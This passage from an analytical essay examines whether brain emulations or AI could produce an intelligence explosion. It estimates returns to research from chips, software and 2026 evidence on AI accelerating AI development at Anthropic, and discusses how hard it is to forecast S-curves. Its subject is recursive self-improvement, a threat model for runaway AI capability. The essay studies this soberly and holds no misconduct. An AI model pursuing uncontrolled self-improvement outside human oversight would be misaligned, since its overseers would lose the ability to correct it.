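Each doubling is harder than the last in every row, including the one that ends in an explosion. With r = 1.5, a thousandfold gain makes the next doubling 100 times as hard as the first, but by then there are 1,000 times as many researchers. If recalcitrance means the work needed for each doubling, it can rise during an explosion, as long as it grows more slowly than the workforce. If it means the work needed for each step of equal size, as Bostrom's equation implies, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and an explosion requires recalcitrance to fall.

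Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the second meaning to criticize Bostrom. He also found exponential growth with constant recalcitrance. When he instead let recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence, as it might if the system used up the easy discoveries first, growth became nearly linear. These are the r = 1 and r = 0.5 cases of Shulman's model. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive, since he had no evidence about which case is real.

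In one calculation, Bostrom went further in the other direction and let recalcitrance fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) gives the result: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom's justification was that computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. By 2014 it took about 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the old rate as it had in 1971. That objection alone is enough to reject the calculation, but Thorstad also denies that a computer with twice the capacity is twice as intelligent.

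Thorstad argues more broadly that the problem itself makes ideas harder to find, whoever is working on it, so replacing people with machines does not help. One of his examples is drug research, where a billion dollars led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He adds that even when returns diminish slowly, the decline becomes severe over many rounds of improvement.

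Thorstad is right that ems would have the same remaining shortcuts to find as people. But unlike better drugs, which do not add pharmacologists, cheaper ems add engineers. Evidence that research gets harder therefore cannot show whether progress will slow unless it is compared with how fast the workforce grows. Thorstad is more convincing on how long rapid growth could last. He accepts that the first improvements to an em might come quickly, but objects that Bostrom gives no reason to expect them to be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. A rapid thousandfold improvement that then reached a limit would be consistent with his position.

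### Better minds and smaller gains

The feedback Shulman describes comes from having more ems, since a cheaper em is no more intelligent than before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered machines that design more intelligent machines. His argument relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the original.

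Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. But much depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If they are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, so that the hundredth is a hundredth of the first, the total has no upper limit, although intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double.

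He replied that a 10 per cent increase would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing machines. Both objections seem correct, and they leave the thesis with little support.

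Chalmers did not claim that his proportionality thesis applied directly to brain emulations (ems). Emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, so emulation is not what he calls an extendible method. He thought that ems on fast hardware or in large groups could help find one. Efficiency gains do not depend on the thesis, because if an em costs half as much, the same budget pays for twice as many researchers.

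The computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out in a 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, that chess programs had gained rating points at a steady rate for over thirty years, while computing power and the quality of the algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines is similar, he argued, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, which is barely faster than linear growth. Thorstad makes a similar point with Go, protein folding, weather forecasts and the search for oil.

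Ord shows that the choice of scale produces much of this effect. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means that the stronger player should score 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. The same thirty years can therefore be described as a steady rise in rating or an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed scale to settle which description to use. The cost of an em does not have this problem, because the number of researchers a project can run does not depend on a choice of scale.

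Returns to research could still be logarithmic when ems do the work. Suppose efficiency is 1 plus the natural logarithm of s. With hardware for 10,000 ems, efficiency doubles in a little over a year, much as it does when r = 1 or r = 0.5. But a tenfold gain takes about 900 years. A thousand times more hardware would cut that to under a year, but a second tenfold gain would require about 10⁴³ times the original research, which no realistic amount of hardware could achieve.

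Yudkowsky objects that history is a poor guide for forecasts of this kind. People invented farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use the profits to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's algorithms. He expects growth to be much faster once a mind can do those things, so estimates of returns based on human history would be too low. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating from the past, but it doesn't tell us what the returns would be. It also applies only partly to ems, which could run faster and make more copies of themselves but would have ordinary human brains until somebody learned how to improve one. Yudkowsky commented at the time that Hanson's scenario was "more of the same but faster", and that its ems were just people in silicon instead of carbon.

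Benthall's other argument is about what a mind could gain by changing itself. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence, and argues that a system can improve its predictions by itself only until its calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It can improve its initial assumptions only by learning from data, which it has to get by interacting with the outside world. Further progress then requires more computers and observations. This argument establishes that self-modification has a limit, but not that the limit is close. If the first version of the example em were wasteful enough, it could become 1,000 times cheaper and still be well within Benthall's limits. An em project could also gather much of its data by running tests on its own machines.

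### After efficiency levels off

A project whose ems were already as efficient as possible could still run more of them by adding hardware, and their number would double whenever the amount of computing doubled. The project would grow at the ordinary pace of chip production, unless the ems sped that up too. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which machine researchers have taken over the design of computers. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

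Solomonoff's series requires every part of the work to speed up. Ord points out that chips have needed ever more researchers and money to keep improving, and that each new generation takes a minimum time to produce. If each generation spends three months in the factory, the project gets at most four a year. Better hardware could restart growth after the software levelled off, but that growth would be slower than the software burst, and its rate would depend on the factories.

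Better minds might help more, because they add to the research without using more computers. If q is the quality of an average researcher, the research rate is h × e × q. If efficiency grows as s^0.6 and quality as s^0.5, neither would cause an explosion alone, but together they make the research rate grow as s^1.1, just above the threshold when there is no parallel penalty. If efficiency then reaches its limit, the research rate grows only as s^0.5, so research continues to speed up, but by a smaller percentage each year.

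Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computing students could replace the best AI researcher alive, as the usual models imply. His objection is a reason to treat the quality of researchers separately from their number. If some discoveries need a better mind and not just more minds, ten million copies of a good engineer could be stuck on a problem that one improved em would solve. Quality gains would then be worth more than the formula suggests, and they might come from changes to the brain model that didn't affect its cost.

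The ems could also build an AI that is not an em. In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman imagined a researcher who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as people. He asked whether the copies would really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. They would have working brain emulations to experiment on, and the lower limit on an em's cost would not apply to an AI of a different design. Hanson replied that his scenario assumed there was no other kind of machine intelligence.

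## Measured returns to research effort

Shulman's feedback leads to an explosion only if r is above 1, and nobody can measure r for ems before ems exist. Researchers have estimated r for other things that people improve, including computer chips and several kinds of software. Their estimates range from about 0.25, well below the threshold, to more than 7, well above it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

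The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. If yearly research on a product grows by 10 per cent a year and the product's efficiency by 20 per cent, r is about 2. This estimate works only when research has grown at a steady rate for a long time, because otherwise cumulative research does not grow at the same rate as yearly research. In the next table the true r is always 1, so efficiency grows as fast as cumulative research.

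| History of the project, observed for three years | Yearly growth in research | Yearly growth in efficiency | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research has always grown by 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Research growth has just jumped from 10% to 40% a year | 40% | 16% | 0.4 |
| Constant staff, in years 3 to 5 of a new project | 0% | 36% | infinite |

A rush of investment after the first em would make the estimate of r too low, and a small new team that never hired anyone would make it far too high. Delays would also make the estimate too low after a hiring boom, because if a shortcut takes two years to test, this year's efficiency reflects the research of two years ago.

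The quality of researchers also changes. A headcount weights all researchers equally, so it overstates the growth in research effort if a field hires less able people as it grows. Many economists instead divide research spending by wages, since weaker researchers usually earn less. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that this may not fully correct the problem, because the last person hired can be less productive than the average.

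Deciding whose research to count is even harder. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow count gives a lower r because it starts from almost nothing and grows much faster.

### Chips and the economy

The best-known study of the subject is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as percentage growth divided by the number of researchers, and find it falling in every field they examine. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

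Bloom and colleagues explain in the 2017 working version that they got this figure by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average earnings of American men with a college degree. Many of these companies also worked on other things, so the economists tried several ways of estimating the share of research that went to semiconductors, mostly from patents. In 1970, for instance, three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 per cent were. The table adds the r that each count implies if chips improved by 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014.

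| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Narrow, weighted by each company's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

Intel's figure is so different because the company accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Research effort on an em project would be hard to measure for the same reason. The project's own staff would be the easiest to count, but it would also depend on neuroscientists and chip designers elsewhere.

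Steady progress in chips depended on growing research effort. If research had stopped growing in 1971, a chip in 2014 would have held a little over 1,100 times as many transistors as one in 1971, instead of three million times as many, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years. These figures assume that r was 5.2 throughout and that research grew as fast before 1971 as it actually did afterwards.

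Still, every r in the table is far above 1. As in Shulman's model, research can get harder with each doubling and still cause an explosion if the product does the research. Denser chips helped chip designers but did not replace them. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had already become some 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the early ones did and, unsurprisingly, took more people.

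The estimate of r also depends on how output is measured. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on its area, so an analyst who measured how many fit along one edge would count half as many doublings and get an r of 2.6 from the same history. This is less of a problem with ems, because the project would care directly about the cost of a second of thought.

Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell 41-fold for the American economy as a whole. New inventions can make up for diminishing returns within old ones, as electric power did when steam engines had become hard to improve, but they did not do so enough to keep research productivity constant. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth, meaning growth in what the economy produces from given labour and capital, did not rise. Research productivity also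 fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies in their sample.

For the American economy, these data imply an r of about 0.3, so doubling productivity would take roughly ten times all previous research. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a more careful statistical method and got 0.25, but they also found surprisingly little evidence that research had driven productivity. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.97, so the 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for separating one effect from another. A model in which the number of researchers had no effect on productivity fitted almost as well. It would be strange if research had no effect, but these data can't establish the connection, so anyone who takes r = 0.3 from this study has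 to assume it.

### Returns in software

Software is closer to emulation, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted its rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of test games completed each day on its developers' shared testing platform.

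| Field | Period | r, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Recognizing images | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

For Stockfish, dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate, probably because the project was young at the start and its cumulative testing grew much faster than its daily testing. The model also puts the parallel penalty at about 0.4, so doubling the number of tests a day raises the rate of progress by only about 30 per cent. The estimate of r is below 1, but not by enough to exclude an explosion. Since the input is a number of tests, the estimate measures the returns to computing as much as to human thought.

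The other four estimates use far less information. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had one figure for total progress over the period and a count of people who had published papers on the subject. For SAT solvers, they inferred the progress figure. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider had concluded, in a sentence about 200 test problems, that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned this into a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, and the highest r in the table depends on that figure.

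The choice of period can matter just as much. The estimate for linear programming uses the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured after 2001. Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004 show progress more than four times as fast. If the number of authors grew at the same rate in both periods, r would have been about 7 in the earlier one. Forecasters using this method in 2004 and 2020 could therefore have disagreed about whether the field was far above the threshold or close to it.

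*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, uses an r of 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues' results. This value fairly summarizes the central estimates, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The data support only the conclusion that r for software has often been near 1, and higher than for the economy as a whole.

### When r falls near a limit

A single value of r can describe past progress well and still fail later, because improvement has to stop once software is as efficient as it can be. Eth and Davidson argue that automating AI research could cause an explosion of progress in software alone. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden ask how fast such an explosion would be and how far it would go. Their model has separate parameters for the distance to the limits of software, the value of r, the penalty for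 parallel work, and the initial speedup when AI takes over the research.

The distance matters even when it is large. In the earlier example of a burst that ends, r stayed at 1.5 until efficiency had risen a thousandfold, and then improvement stopped abruptly. Suppose instead that r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.15 with each doubling, so that it would reach zero just after the tenth doubling. Everything else is as before, with 10,000 ems at the start and no parallel penalty.

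| Doubling of efficiency | r during that doubling | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 5.0 months |
| 3rd | 1.2 | 4.3 months |
| 5th | 0.9 | 5.5 months |
| 7th | 0.6 | 14 months |
| 8th | 0.45 | 3 years |
| 9th | 0.3 | 17 years |

The first five doublings take two years and would bring efficiency to 32 times its starting value. They arrive at nearly equal intervals, so the project's records would show neither an explosion nor a slowdown. The burst with a constant r reached a thousandfold gain in 21 months, but this one would need centuries. Anyone estimating r from the first two years would get an average above 1, and could predict little about what came next unless they noticed the steady downward trend.

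### Research that needs computing power

All these estimates treat research effort as a single input, but AI research needs both researchers and computers to test their ideas on. A large supply of machine researchers could make up for a shortage of computers by planning experiments better, but if that doesn't work, the extra researchers would mostly wait for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research output rises when only the number of researchers grows, assuming that researchers and computing matter equally at first.

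| σ | With 10 times as many researchers | With 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the output | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. An explosion in software alone would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as research went on that a constant human team could cause an explosion by itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, considered that fairly implausible, so they tried to measure σ.

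One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. On this evidence, researchers and computers replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then changed only how they measured experiments. They counted how many experiments nearly as large as the latest models a company can afford, because researchers may need experiments of that size. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even as each calculation got cheaper. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without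 more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, and none of the figures for research computing come from the companies' own accounts. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of the computing used for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption by itself keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their paper is most useful for showing that whether an explosion is possible could depend on how large the necessary experiments are.

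### AI that helps to develop AI

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of their developers' work for people to look for direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared in September, measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. It estimates that progress would accelerate without more people or computers only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggested that each point had raised productivity by about 9 per cent since AI agents began writing code. At that rate, a gain of ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration requires a fourfold increase. The effect of each point appeared to be growing, however.

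Such estimates depend on the value of engineers' output. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Kwa says some colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, disagree.

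METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the results in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

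Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The public evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the public evidence for its cause. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

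If AI did cause most of it, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments does not rise, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are now being used up sooner. Anthropic's employees informally reported a factor of about twelve, which is close to her estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity and her calculation assumes a σ of 1.

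### Why a fast year may not last

A one-time improvement in research tools is enough to speed up progress temporarily. Suppose a company's research has long grown by 65 per cent a year, and new AI tools then permanently double what its researchers get done. Progress runs at 1.7 times its old pace in the first year, 1.3 times in the second, 1.2 in the third and 1.1 in the fourth. This happens whatever the value of r, because faster research also enlarges the stock of past work that each new advance has to add to. An evaluator who compared the first year with earlier years would correctly measure an acceleration, but it would already be fading.

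Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic. Hiring and growing computing power used to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, but they can sustain only the old pace. AI's help has to keep growing to maintain twice that pace without more computing. She thinks it probably will, because better models will automate more of the work, and she thinks the feedback could then compound very quickly. This is a reasonable forecast of the feedback's strength, but the doubling so far is compatible with an r above or below 1.

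A single jump can also look like a faster rate over so short a time. If progress continued at its old pace for a year and one new model brought an extra year's worth of gains, the average rate for that year would double. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Those scores do make it less likely, though a few more models from the same company over the same few months are still a small sample.

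METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and Mowshowitz regards this as one of its central findings. But diminishing returns would be hard to see in a year when research effort was rising several-fold, because they would show up only as a gap between how much effort had grown and how much faster progress had become. METR had access to data on this, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

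*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives further reasons for caution. Its condition for acceleration can hold at one time and fail later, as people, data or computers become scarce. Past advances in algorithms have depended on ever larger amounts of computing, and limited electricity and capital may slow the growth in computing. Models could also improve rapidly at the well-defined tasks that help AI research without improving as much at other tasks.

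### Copied minds and trained ones

Engineers at an AI company choose a model's design and training method, and the model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well on a vast amount of data. An em project starts with a mind that already works and tries to run it with less computing, so the evidence from AI applies only partly to ems.

Shortages of computing for experiments should be less serious for ems, because each efficiency gain reduces the computing needed to run a test subject. For their pessimistic estimate, Whitfill and Wu assume instead that experiments have to grow along with the models.

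The range of possible improvements is probably narrower for ems than for AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026 to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The cost therefore halved about every nine months. AI engineers could discard any part of the old design, but an em's programmers don't have that freedom, so r could be lower for ems from the start, or fall sooner, than the AI figures suggest.

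The feedback would also start more abruptly than with AI. AI so far helps with some research tasks more than others, whereas ems could take over nearly all of an engineer's desk work soon after they became cheaper than people. Measurements of research progress before that point would be of little use for predicting the pace afterwards. Once ems were doing the work, r might be easier to measure than it is for AI, because managers would know exactly how many ems were working and for how long, while METR had to infer how much of Anthropic's research was due to its models.

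## Forecasting from the first years of improvement

An observer who had followed the first em for a year or two would know how fast its cost had fallen, but not how far it could fall. The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, an S-curve on which

proportional growth = k × (1 − x/M)

Here x is the em's efficiency, M is the ceiling, and k is the initial growth rate, when x is tiny compared with M. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is 5 per cent below k. A project that at first doubled its efficiency every 12 months would then double it every 12.6 months, a difference too small to detect reliably in a two-year record.

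### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and has a ceiling of either 100 or 1,000. The starting growth rate is 3 per cent higher with the lower ceiling.

| Years | Efficiency, ceiling of 100 | Efficiency, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 38 | 52 |
| 6 | 83 | 288 |
| 10 | 99.7 | 957 |

For the first two years, the curves never differ by more than 1.5 per cent. Programmers can time a piece of code more precisely than that, but improvements come in uneven steps, and an em's cost also varies with what it is doing. If these effects typically shift each figure by 10 per cent, telling the curves apart would take hundreds of independent measurements. The gap is obvious by the end of the fourth year, but by then a project with the lower ceiling has made four-fifths of the doublings it will ever make.

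Early data can at least rule out a very low ceiling, because with a ceiling of 10, growth would have fallen by nearly half after two years.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to find out how much data a forecaster needs. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. The project with the lower ceiling would reach the halfway point after four and a half years. The blog post *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) gives a much stricter rule from research on drug responses, where a fit is poor unless the data reach 95 per cent of the maximum effect. The same project would reach 95 per cent of its ceiling in its eighth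 year, when little improvement would be left to forecast.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitting programs put the ceiling as low as the data allow. He corrects for this by fitting the curve several times and keeping the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

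Marketing managers used to ask Modis what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He answered that competitors had done so many times in the period his data covered, so the curve already allowed for it. That answer is reasonable for an industry with a long history, but an em project might not have changed its basic approach in its first two years, in which case forecasters couldn't use its record to predict the effect of such a change.

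### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster can also leave the ceiling out. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond assume that a technology's cost falls by the same average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock whose effect never fades. If the forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

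τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average. When the average is estimated from five years of changes, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times that of a one-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested this by making over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data before each date. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

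They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. If the em whose efficiency rose 7.3-fold in two years kept improving at that pace, it would become about 150 times cheaper over the next five years. Based on the relation between speed and shocks in their data, the typical error on this forecast is a factor of 26 in either direction, so the em might become 6 times cheaper or almost 4,000 times cheaper. That range is too narrow because it ignores the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. It also extrapolates slightly, because no technology in the data improved quite that fast. The project's own record would be too short to replace this estimate from other technologies, since the full formula needs more than three yearly changes.

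### Which technologies to compare

Because there is so little data about the em itself, a forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster compares the em with. The table starts from the same 7.3-fold gain and shows the further gain over the next eight years under three comparisons.

| Comparison | Assumption | Further gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single design | Programming can save 14- to 47-fold in all, as in the earlier worked example | 2- to 6-fold |
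| A whole technology | Cost falls as fast as for solar modules (10% a year) or transistors (39% a year) | 2- to 55-fold |
| A technology that improves its own research | Shulman's model with r from 0.5 to 1.5 and hardware for 10,000 ems | 5-fold, up to whatever the floor allows |

A single design is the right comparison while the project keeps the same level of biological detail and the same chips. The whole technology is a better comparison for a buyer, who doesn't care whether an em gets cheaper through better code, simpler neurons or new hardware. The third comparison applies only once ems are cheap enough to do the research, so a project might start in the first row and end in the last.

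The quality of the evidence also differs between the comparisons. There are decades of cost data for whole technologies, though the collections favour products that lasted. Only AI since about 2025 comes close to the third case, and the evidence on it covers a short period and is disputed. The last row's forecast does not have the same standing as the second's, because its range comes from a model rather than recorded data.

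### Years, output or research

The same record of improvement can look steady, slowing or accelerating, depending on what the forecaster plots on the horizontal axis. Here is an invented project that doubles its efficiency every year.

| End of year | Efficiency | Hours of em labour sold so far (millions) | Researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 600 |
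| 4 | 16 | 64 | 3,600 |

Progress is perfectly steady over time. It speeds up relative to cumulative output, because each doubling of cumulative hours sold brings a third of a doubling in efficiency at first, then half a doubling, then a full one. It slows down relative to research, because each doubling of research brings a full doubling in efficiency at first, then 0.63 of a doubling, then 0.39.

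Whether time or cumulative research is the better axis for a forecast depends on how fast research will grow. This project kept up its yearly pace of improvement in the fourth year by increasing its cumulative research sixfold. If cumulative research only doubled in the fifth year and the returns exponent stayed at 0.39, efficiency would rise by 31 per cent instead of 100.

Basing a forecast on cumulative output instead of years seldom makes it much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compares the two methods and finds that their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Research effort might be a more useful measure, but few industries have published good records of it.

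Modis gives an example in which the choice matters a great deal. He fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. On the first, revenue levels off and stays there. On the second, revenue peaks and then declines, as it would for a product that eventually stops selling. Modis preferred the second and thought Microsoft might have filled half of its market by 2007, which would have put the peak at about that time. By 2025 its revenue was more than five times as high, without adjusting for inflation. He had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became "a different species", and its move into cloud computing may qualify. But such a broad exception makes the forecast very hard to disprove, and a forecast that an em will plateau "unless someone finds a new approach" has the same weakness.

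### Forecasts that failed

For years, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly installations of solar panels staying roughly flat or rising slowly. Actual installations rose from about 8 gigawatts in 2009 to roughly 100 in 2019. The agency says these are scenarios based on governments' policies, not forecasts. But governments kept adopting more ambitious policies, partly because panels kept getting cheaper, and a scenario with fixed policies leaves out that feedback.

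Extrapolating the price trend worked better but still underestimated how fast prices would fall. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast solar module prices from 2013 onward. Their central estimate for 2030 works out at about 15 cents a watt, and they gave a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The price had fallen below 15 cents by 2024.

Forecasts of aircraft speed failed in the opposite direction, because forecasters overestimated demand for faster planes. In the 1960s, American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could convert it to carry freight once faster planes had taken its passengers. Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered service.

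Nuclear power is a worse failure, because its costs rose. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades American forecasts of those costs were too low by a factor of about three. They also warn that experts may have an interest in the outcome or may copy one another. The same could be true of people forecasting an em's future cost, since many of them would work for the project or its rivals.

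These cases don't show that forecasters generally expect too much or too little. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, progress over long horizons was slightly slower than the trend predicted, but they found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead.

### Reports of a slowdown in AI

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that AI progress was levelling off. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement over its predecessor than earlier models had been. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

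METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its growth showed no slowdown. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the doubling time fell from 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year.

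The reports were only about pretraining, and developers had already found another source of improvement in training models to reason through a problem before answering. Gains from pretraining then sped up too. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Sutskever may have been right in 2024 that pretraining had plateaued, but the plateau did not last.

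A fitted S-curve did no better than the news reports. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, and the best models could then do tasks of about one and a half to two hours, so this curve implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives estimates of about five hours for the leading model in January 2026 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complicated model, with separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. This model nearly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. They reasonably offered it as an alternative that the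 data could not exclude, and said new breakthroughs could keep growth going.

Forecasters who expected growth also had trouble predicting its pace. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, and by March she thought this was much too low. In November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, but on a new set of harder tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

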